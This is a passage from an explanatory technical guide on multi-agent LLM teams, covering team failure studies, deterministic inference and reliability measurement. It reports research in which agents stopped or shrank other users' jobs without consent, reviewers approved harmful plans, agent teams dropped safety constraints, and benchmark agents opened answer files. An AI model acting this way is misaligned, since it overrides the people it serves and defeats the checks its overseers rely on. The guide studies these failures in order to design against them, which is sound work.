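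Automatic recovery is also risky if it loosens a limit after a violation. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to such systems because an attacker can provoke violations until the limit is too loose to stop them. The shop can still pay a wrongly blocked refund the next day, but it may never recover one paid by mistake. When a claim hits a hard limit, the harness should keep the limit and call the manager.

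Good contracts for individual agents don't guarantee that the team will behave well. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further measurable difference.

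As a rough illustration, suppose the shop's policy checker and reviewer each get 1 percent of claims wrong. They would both be wrong on the same claim about once every ten days if their errors were independent, but nine or ten times a day if their errors overlapped as much as in that experiment.

### How teams fail

A specification is more useful if its writer knows what usually goes wrong. The best-known list of failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, and noted what they saw without using preset categories. Three of them then labelled small batches of the same traces and revised the category definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). An LLM then used the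 definitions to label 1,642 traces. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

The failures fall into 14 kinds, in three groups. System design failures make up 44.2 percent and include repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished and disobeying the task's requirements. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 percent. In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The login needed a phone number, but the phone agent didn't tell the supervisor, which didn't ask, so the login attempts kept failing. The remaining 23.5 percent are verification failures, in which agents stop too early, or check the work badly or not at all. One ChatDev team's chess program compiled and passed review but failed in use because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

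Better role assignment improved results in ChatDev, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended the discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4 percent, and adding a check against the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6 percent, both without a change of model. The models were GPT-4o and others from the same period, so the mix of failures is probably different in today's teams.

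The list also measures how often a behaviour occurs, not how often it causes a failure. Step repetition is the most common item at 15.7 percent, but some repetition is part of searching for an answer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found step repetition in 71 percent of one model's successful traces and 59 percent of its failed ones.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later extended the list by sorting 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 runs contained every broad category and about four-fifths of the detailed types, but finding nearly all the detailed types took 2,000 runs. The shop can therefore learn a lot from reading 50 failed claims, though it will miss the rare failures, which may be the expensive ones.

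*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep information private. It includes failures that could not have occurred in Cemri and colleagues' teams, which shared a workspace. Other researchers try to identify which agent and which step caused a failure, according to the overview in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). One tool for this, AgenTracer, was trained partly on runs in which its makers had planted faults.

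### Better results, worse conduct

Cemri and colleagues studied teams that failed at their task, but a team can also succeed at its task while breaking rules that a single agent would have kept. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting proposals based on US agencies' actions against companies, for example over discriminatory lending, and two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better on average than single agents did, but complied less with the standards of conduct that Anthropic publishes for its models.

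Single agents refused more often, which raised their conduct scores, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap on the proposals. The gap was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

The traces suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent split the work, the other agents tended to drop any constraint that wasn't in their own instructions. An agent that only prepared financial projections didn't consider who might be harmed, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, when agents with broader roles objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the refund team, a payer whose instructions contain only rule 6 has no reason to question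 a new account number. Every agent should therefore get rules 1 to 3 along with the rules for its own role.

The gap doesn't appear with every model. With Claude Opus 4.5 it nearly closed on the proposals and on one software task but stayed the same on the other. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for GPT-4.1, whose conduct scores were low in both arrangements, or for GPT-5-mini, which had trouble even sending emails in the right format.

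### One manager, eight coders and two impossible goals

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the gap and tests ways to close it. In the main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program must catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

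No program can catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. The test set has 100 patients, and 28 of them have sepsis. Catching 95 percent of those cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. A program that stays within $1,000 can treat at most 14, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents know both goals and have to choose a compromise.

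The basic team had one manager, which split the job into eight parts, and eight coders, which each did one part and couldn't message one another. All nine ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. The share of sepsis cases the team caught was lower than a single agent's by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The difference was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

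Newer models therefore don't reliably solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found that the gap on this task almost vanished with Opus 4.5, but here the gap was large with two of that model's successors. The teams were set up differently, however.

The table shows how many more sepsis cases each alternative caught than the basic team, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
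|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. The safety document stated the safety requirements. The manager wrote it before splitting up the work and gave it to every coder. Teams reliably returned to the range of single agents only when they had both a safety lead and a safety document.

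### Why a safety lead helped and reviewers didn't

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists studying bystanders have found that people are less likely to deal with a problem when somebody else could. To test this explanation, the researchers had an LLM read the transcripts and record whether any agent tried the finished program on real data, whether any saw it miss sepsis cases, and whether any attempted a fix. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them.

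A mediation analysis then estimated how much of a difference disappears once testing, noticing and fixing are taken into account. Across the five models, a single agent scored on average 24.1 points higher than the basic team. Among runs that were alike in those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, too small to tell apart from chance. The behaviours therefore account for 84 percent of the gap. They also account for 76 percent of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6 percent of the safety document's. The document probably helped by making each coder more cautious in its own part.

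This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, but not the behaviours, so something else about a run could have led to both more testing and a better score. The LLM that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each label with a quotation, which limits the resulting bias but doesn't remove it.

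Neither ordinary review nor safety-focused review reliably closed the gap, whether the reviewers were extra agents, the other coders or the manager. One reason may be that reviewers in Shen and colleagues' traces tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one itself. A reviewer who checks one coder's part can also find it correct even though the whole program discharges people with sepsis.

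Group chat let the coders share information, but none of them had the job of acting on it. Adding group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal and Opus 4.6 not at all. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Neither did having coders report concerns to the manager, which could read the files but not edit them. The safety lead had both the duty to check the whole program and the power to change it. Rule 7 gives the refund team's reviewer a similar position.

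The second software task gives weaker support. Agents had to recommend 50 news articles with at most 5 percent misinformation and at least 5 million views. Neither goal could be met even on its own, because any 50 articles from the test set included at least five false ones and the 50 most viewed had only 4.3 million views in total. With four of the models, the basic team scored 12 to 17 points below a single agent. With Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on sepsis, the team scored 3 points below.

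The document and lead together were again the most reliable remedy, but they closed only about two-thirds of the average gap, and the lead alone closed almost none of it. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 16 percent of the gap, a share that wasn't statistically significant. Agents in the basic team noticed harm in only about 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent on sepsis, so failure to act on noticed harm can't explain much of the gap. On consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise the team's conduct above a single agent's.

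All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and Shen and colleagues' results for GPT models suggest that other models may behave differently. The tasks also force a choice between two goals, which most refund claims don't, since a valid £38 claim, for example, has one right answer.

A single agent may also be the wrong standard of good conduct. With Mythos Preview, teams with the document and lead caught about 25 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a single agent did, but teams generally achieve this by treating more patients, at an extra $3,500 each. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the hospital wants, and nobody had told the agents which goal came first. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a task description that ranked the two goals, but a ranking such as rule 3 takes only one sentence, so the shop should include it anyway.

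### When each agent serves a different person

Every agent so far has worked for one owner. Suppose instead that the shop has ten replacement kettles left and 14 customers send their own AI assistants to ask for one. Each assistant can serve its customer well while the group does badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this kind of problem in 77 scenarios with four kinds of shared resource, comparing one agent that served everyone with a team that had a separate agent for each user.

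In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the maximum possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

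More communication didn't always help. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them, though teams could read shared patient notes either way. In 80 percent of the cases where an urgent patient's details arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents mostly booked a later day instead of moving another patient's appointment. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from other callers, raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator reached 84.3 percent, but without the extra instructions.

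Which remedy worked depended on the setting. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent to set priorities improved results at every team size. With group food orders and travel bookings, letting only a lead agent check out did about as well as rerunning the task. The problem was that agents completed the order before reading their messages. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the user's request, compared with 46 percent on a plain rerun.

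LLMs helped write all these scenarios. LLM judges also decided what counted as taking over a job without consent, and nobody checked their labels against human ones. The main outcomes are more reliable because software scored them directly from the logs. The shop with ten kettles would do best with one agent or program that sees all 14 requests, and a written rule for who gets a kettle first.

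## Finding and reducing the sources of varying output

A good specification removes the gaps that agents would otherwise fill with their own assumptions, but the refund team can still grant a claim on Monday and refuse the same claim on Tuesday under the same instructions. The shop then has to find the cause, because a remedy for one source of variation usually does nothing for the others. For example, reducing the model's randomness won't help if the delivery database returned two different results.

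### The random choice of the next token

An LLM writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every possible token, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature.

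Suppose that at temperature 1 the policy checker has a 90 percent chance of choosing "grant" as its next token and a 10 percent chance of choosing "refuse". Over 1,000 identical claims, it would refuse about 100. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and it would refuse about 12. At temperature zero, the server uses greedy decoding, which means it always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling. The policy checker would then grant all 1,000 claims, or refuse all 1,000 if "refuse" had the highest score.

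The shop can also keep the random draws but make them repeatable with a seed, a number that determines their sequence. Both methods give the same text every time only if the scores are the same every time, and on most servers they aren't.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) uses two sums to show the consequence:

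- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Writing 0.1 + 1e20 exactly takes 22 digits, but a standard 64-bit number keeps about 16, so the computer rounds the result back to 1e20 and the subtraction leaves zero. In the other sum, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab added four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is always zero.

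An LLM's scores come from billions of additions, usually in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. BF16 stores 1.00012 as 1, for example. This rounding can make an LLM inconsistent only when the order of the additions changes, since the same additions in the same order always give the same error.

### How one token flips and the texts part

Most changes in rounding don't change the output, because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, in which a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. In one answer, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so it wrote "know". In the other, it wrote "have", which had a probability of 46.65 percent, compared with 46.64 percent for "know".

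Rounding can remove even a lead of six points. The lead of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.125 between the two scores, which is the natural logarithm of 49.75/43.91. For a BF16 number between 16 and 32, 0.125 is a single rounding step.

Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most never matched again for more than a few tokens.

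Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City".

Both statements are true, so the text can change without changing the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately by sending the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K to a server at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. The Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, so someone tracking only the average would have missed the changed answers.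 If refund decisions were equally sensitive, about 25 of the shop's 1,000 daily claims would depend on how busy the server was.

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on five benchmarks with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU (the processors that run LLMs), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

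| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

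The 9.15-point variation is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three of them. The same model varied by about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500. A single server also keeps the same GPUs from hour to hour. However, answer lengths varied by about 9,000 tokens for both reasoning models on AIME'24, which would affect the bill of a customer who pays by the token.

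More digits help by making each rounding step much smaller. On MATH500, the first model's texts diverged on over 90 percent of problems in BF16 and on 2.2 percent in FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses a third less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of texts diverged with it. Extra digits make flips rare, but the order of the additions can still change.

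### Why a busy server changes the order

A server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a request needs the sum of four numbers and the GPU has two free processors. If the request is alone, one processor adds *a* + *b*, the other adds *c* + *d*, and the GPU combines the results. If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in turn. The two methods can give totals that differ in the last digit.

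Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes this explanation. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time. The operations an LLM uses to generate text don't depend on which thread finishes first. The server would give identical outputs for an identical set of requests, but no customer controls what the other customers send.

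Caching can also make an agent's output vary. On every turn the harness sends the whole conversation again, and the server may have kept its calculations for the earlier part. Xin and colleagues explain that a server that reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 groups its additions differently from one that reads all 150 at once. The refund agent's fourth reply can therefore depend on whether the server still has the first three in its cache.

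### What identical outputs cost

Batch invariance means a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it with kernels that always divide the additions the same way. When the lab repeated the Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A fixed division is slower because it can't suit both a full batch and an empty one. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a job of 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved one. For SGLang, an inference engine (the server software that runs a model), LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* soon reported an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with 62 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's improved kernels. The two tests used different workloads, so the figures show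 a clear improvement but not its exact size.

These kernels slow down every request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to switch all of them to the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

LLM-42 lets the server write text quickly and check it afterwards. Suppose the server has written 32 tokens for a refund decision. A second pass recalculates them in a block of fixed size, so the arithmetic never depends on other customers' requests. If all 32 match, the server releases them. If the 20th differs, it keeps the first 19, uses the checker's version of the 20th, discards the rest and continues. Checking is fast because the GPU can recalculate many known tokens at once, whereas it has to write new ones one by one. In the 11-request test, LLM-42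 produced 911 tokens a second. Across eight workloads, it had to redo at most 11 percent of tokens, even when every request needed a repeatable answer.

Two later systems keep most of the fast kernels for all requests. One is CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built partly at Tencent. It processes each prompt separately and, when generating output, adds dummy requests to keep the batch size constant. The team reports 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than with batch-invariant kernels.

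Detent fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Xin and colleagues found that Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, while the deterministic modes of two widely used engines, SGLang and vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time. The largest ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues retested two cases at sustainable loads, the engines' deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

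Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42, which was 15 to 20 percent slower even when only 2 percent of requests needed repeatable answers. The adaptation did slightly better than Detent at processing long documents in bulk when up to a fifth of them needed repeatable answers. One of the checks on the adaptation failed at first, and they changed the check after seeing the data, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

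Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the traffic. It took more than four times as long on one workload when its settings had been tuned for a different workload. New settings can also change the texts, so the shop should treat new settings as a new version of the agent. All these guarantees hold only for one model on one set of hardware and software.

### Models that divide the work between experts

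Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks them by score. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The two experts' outputs may differ by far more than the rounding error.

Fixing the order of the additions prevents this too. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and its 1,000 Feynman texts were still identical. The problem is harder if the model limits how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, because other customers' tokens can fill an expert and push the shop's token to another. This changes the calculation itself, not just its rounding. Detent's guarantee excludes such models because it assumes that a request's output depends mathematically on that request alone. Some 8-bit formats cause a similar problem because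 they scale every number in the batch relative to the largest one.

### What the shop can buy in late 2026

A team that runs an open model on its own servers can turn on batch invariance. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode is still in beta but works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Its developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and other mixture-of-experts models. SGLang's documentation describes a similar mode, off by default, that also accepts seeds, so a team can repeat a random draw exactly. In 2025 LMSYS recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging because it slows inference.

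Customers of commercial models get less control. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic rejects any request that changes the temperature or two related sampling settings from their defaults, so developers can't set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that they can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5.

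OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023 but promised only a "best effort" at repeatable output. It supplied a code with each response so customers could see when its servers had changed. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when both the seed and the code match. A user reports in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the newer Responses interface has no seed parameter and that OpenAI is phasing it out of the older interface.

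In a team built on these services, the output of any model call may vary, and the provider may also change the model without notice. If the shop needs a policy checker whose decisions it can reproduce exactly, it should run that agent on an open model, even if that model is less capable.

### Tool results and finishing order

Even a repeatable model can give a different answer if its context changes. On Monday the record reader reports that the kettle arrived 12 days ago, and on Tuesday it reports 13. A web search may return the same pages in a different order. Details irrelevant to the claim, such as the exact time of a lookup, also enter the context and can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

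The shop can reduce this variation by passing on only the fields that the next agent needs, for example the delivery date without the time of the lookup. For tests, it can give every run the same frozen copy of the database. Live claims need the current database, because another run may have refunded the kettle an hour ago.

Agents that work in parallel add variation through their timing. Suppose ten record readers each check one supplier for the order with damaged goods from ten suppliers. If the coordinator adds their reports to the policy checker's context as they arrive, the reports can appear in more than 3.6 million different sequences. A program can remove this variation by waiting for all ten reports and sorting them by supplier number, but every claim then takes as long as the slowest lookup. Timing matters more when agents compete for something, such as the last replacement kettle,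 which is another reason for a written rule on who comes first.

### Recording a run and playing it back

The shop can also record everything that varied: every model reply and tool result, the order in which messages arrived, and the versions of the prompts and software. To replay the run, the harness repeats the same steps but reads each result from the recording instead of calling the model or the tools. This works with any provider and costs little beyond storage. Replaying a run doesn't repeat any payments, because the harness uses the payment tool's stored result.

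When a customer complains about a refusal, staff can see exactly what each agent had read when it decided. They can also test changes to the ordinary software. For example, if they add a check that compares account numbers, they can replay last month's 30,000 claims and count the payments the check would have blocked.

A replay can't test a new prompt or model, because the recorded replies came from the old ones. The agents have to run live from the first changed step onwards. A replay also doesn't predict what the team will do next time. If the policy checker gets a difficult claim right nine times in ten and the recording is of a correct run, the replay will succeed every time, while one live run in ten will still fail.

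Partial replays are the best way to find the source of variation. The shop can run a disputed claim 50 times with live models but recorded tool results and a fixed message order. If the decisions still differ, the variation comes from the models. If they match, the shop can switch back to live tools, and then let the message order vary, until the differences return. It can also replay a run up to the policy checker's decision and repeat only that step. Fifty runs will usually miss a difference that appears once in a thousand, so matching decisions rule out only the common causes.

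Some providers restrict this kind of experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the harness sends back on the next turn. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a request fails by default if a developer edits an earlier message and sends back the blocks that followed it. If a different account replays the conversation, the service drops the blocks and the model continues without them. An agent continued live from an edited recording may therefore lack some of the reasoning the original agent had.

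### Whether to want determinism at all

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, opposes reducing variation in LLM output. It argues that an LLM assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and that forcing it to give only one hides how unsure it is. In its view, people who test only that answer also miss rare and dangerous behaviour and can't benefit from comparing several lines of reasoning.

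Testing only at temperature zero can miss rare but serious faults. Suppose the payer agrees to send money to a new account in one run out of 200. A test at temperature zero will probably show the payer behaving correctly, however often the shop repeats it. With 300 random runs, the shop has a 78 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Yuan and colleagues also recommend many random runs with error bars for anyone with enough compute, and greedy decoding in FP32 only for those without it.

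Gond and colleagues point out that safety audits and regression tests (which check that a change hasn't broken anything) need exact repetition, though they agree that creative work benefits from varied answers. An engineer who has seen the payer misbehave once in 300 runs must be able to reproduce that run to study it. A recording shows what happened but can't prove that nobody edited it. With a batch-invariant server, an auditor can run the request again and compare the output bit for bit.

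Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish repeatable arithmetic from greedy decoding. On an engine such as SGLang, the shop can test the payer with 300 different seeds, get 300 varied runs, and repeat any one exactly. The objections in *Stochastic CHAOS* apply to testing a single greedy answer, not to preventing server load from changing the answer.

A stronger reason for doubt is that determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and real claims are hardly ever identical. Two customers with the same cracked kettle have different order numbers and describe the damage in different words, so a deterministic team may still pay one and refuse the other. Committees of agents that start out almost identical can also diverge, even when every calculation is exact. For the refund team, batch invariance is worth paying for in testing and auditing, but in live work the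 shop would do better to spend the money on program checks and a good reviewer.

| Source | Remedy | Cost | Variation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of token | Temperature zero or a fixed seed | Temperature zero gives up varied answers; a seed costs almost nothing | Scores still change with server load; some commercial models refuse these settings |
| Rounding | 32-bit arithmetic | About twice the memory and time | Occasional flips, on 2.2% of problems in one test |
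| Batch size and caching | Batch-invariant kernels, fixed batch sizes, or checking and rolling back tokens | From about 4% more time per token to several times as much | Differences between hardware, software versions and settings |
| Expert routing | A batch-invariant mode tested on that model | As for batch size | Models in which other requests can fill an expert |
| Tool results | Frozen data or recorded results, for tests only | Storage and out-of-date data | Live runs still see new data |
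| Finishing order | A program that waits for all reports and sorts them | Each step takes as long as its slowest agent | The reports themselves can still differ |

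## Measuring how consistent and predictable an agent is

Even with careful engineering, the refund team will decide some claims differently from one run to the next. Before the shop relies on the team, it needs to know how often this happens and whether staff get any warning when a decision is wrong. The shop can't learn either from one run per claim, so it has to run the same claims several times and compare the results.

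Anyone measuring an agent's reliability also has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. They count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a justified hand-over to a person as a success. For the refund team, a run fails if the customer gets the wrong amount or an agent breaks a rule. Passing the manager a claim that rule 8 reserves for the manager counts as a success.

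### Running the test

The shop can use Rabanser and colleagues' procedure with a few changes. It starts with a few hundred old claims in roughly the same mix as its live ones, and staff check what the right outcome is for each. Skipping this check can spoil the results. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline customers, but kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents looked much better calibrated on those 26, because errors in the full set's answer keys had caused confident, correct runs to be marked wrong.

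The agents must not be able to look up the answers to the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the same project, describes how agents working on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, could open a file containing the answer or visit websites that published it. The researchers have since blocked access to both. In the shop's database, an old order may already carry the note "refunded £38", so the test needs a copy of the database that shows each order as it stood when the claim arrived.

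The harness then runs each claim five times, with a fresh copy of the database each time so that one run's refund can't affect another run. These repeats are needed even with the temperature set to zero, because server load can still change the output. The harness saves the trace, cost and duration of every run. At the end of each run, it prompts the agent to rate its confidence that the result is correct, from 0 to 100.

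Further runs test the team under changed conditions. An LLM rewrites each customer's message in five ways that keep its meaning, including with typos and abbreviations ("kettle came cracked, refund pls"). The harness also changes field names and date formats in the database results, and makes some tool calls fail with timeouts or server errors. For each kind of change, the robustness score is the success rate under that change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the team gets 90 percent of the original messages right and 81 percent of the rewritten ones, its robustness score for wording is 0.9.

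### Two agents that both get 80 percent right

Suppose the shop is choosing between two policy checkers that are equally accurate but, like the earlier pair, fail in different ways. Checker A has an 80 percent chance of deciding any given claim correctly. Checker B always gets the same 80 percent of claims right and the other 20 percent wrong.

A and B differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and on pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. For A, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.999, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For B, both are 0.80, because repeating a claim never changes the result.

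pass@k suits work in which a test can pick out the successful attempt. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave coding agents real software bugs to fix, and allowing three attempts raised GPT-5's success from 44 to 58 percent. A shop can't pay a refund three times and keep the best one, so pass^k is the better guide for the refund team.

Comparing an agent's success rate on one run with its rate of succeeding on every one of several runs shows whether its failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread evenly across all of them. GPT-4o succeeded on 60 percent of τ-bench tasks in one run, but it succeeded on all eight runs for only 25 percent of tasks. If it had had a 60 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight runs for under 2 percent of them (0.6⁸). It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

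Outcome consistency measures the same thing task by task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | over 0.999 | 0.80 |
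| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| True outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Expected estimate from five runs | 0.49 | 1 |

The last row shows an upward bias. On about a third of claims, A gets all five runs right by luck and looks perfectly consistent. Averaged over all possible results, its estimated score is 0.49 instead of 0.36. In general, if the true score is *C* and the shop makes *n* independent runs per claim, the expected estimate is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*n*. With five runs, the shop can correct this by multiplying the average estimate by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, which brings A's 0.49 back to 0.36.

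Consistency scores published at different times may not be comparable, because Rabanser and colleagues corrected their formula between an early version of their paper and the final one. The early formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. The final version uses (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the task's success rate.

B's perfect consistency score includes the claims it always gets wrong. Real agents can also be consistent while often being wrong. On the Princeton dashboard, an agent that gets 16.7 percent of tasks right has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that gets 71.1 percent right has 0.71. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* ranks three agents with 20 to 35 percent accuracy above one with 71.5 percent. The shop should therefore always read a consistency score together with the success rate.

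### Comparing paths and costs

Two runs can end with the same £38 refund after different steps. To compare them, the harness writes each run as a list of actions and finds the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. It divides this by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1.

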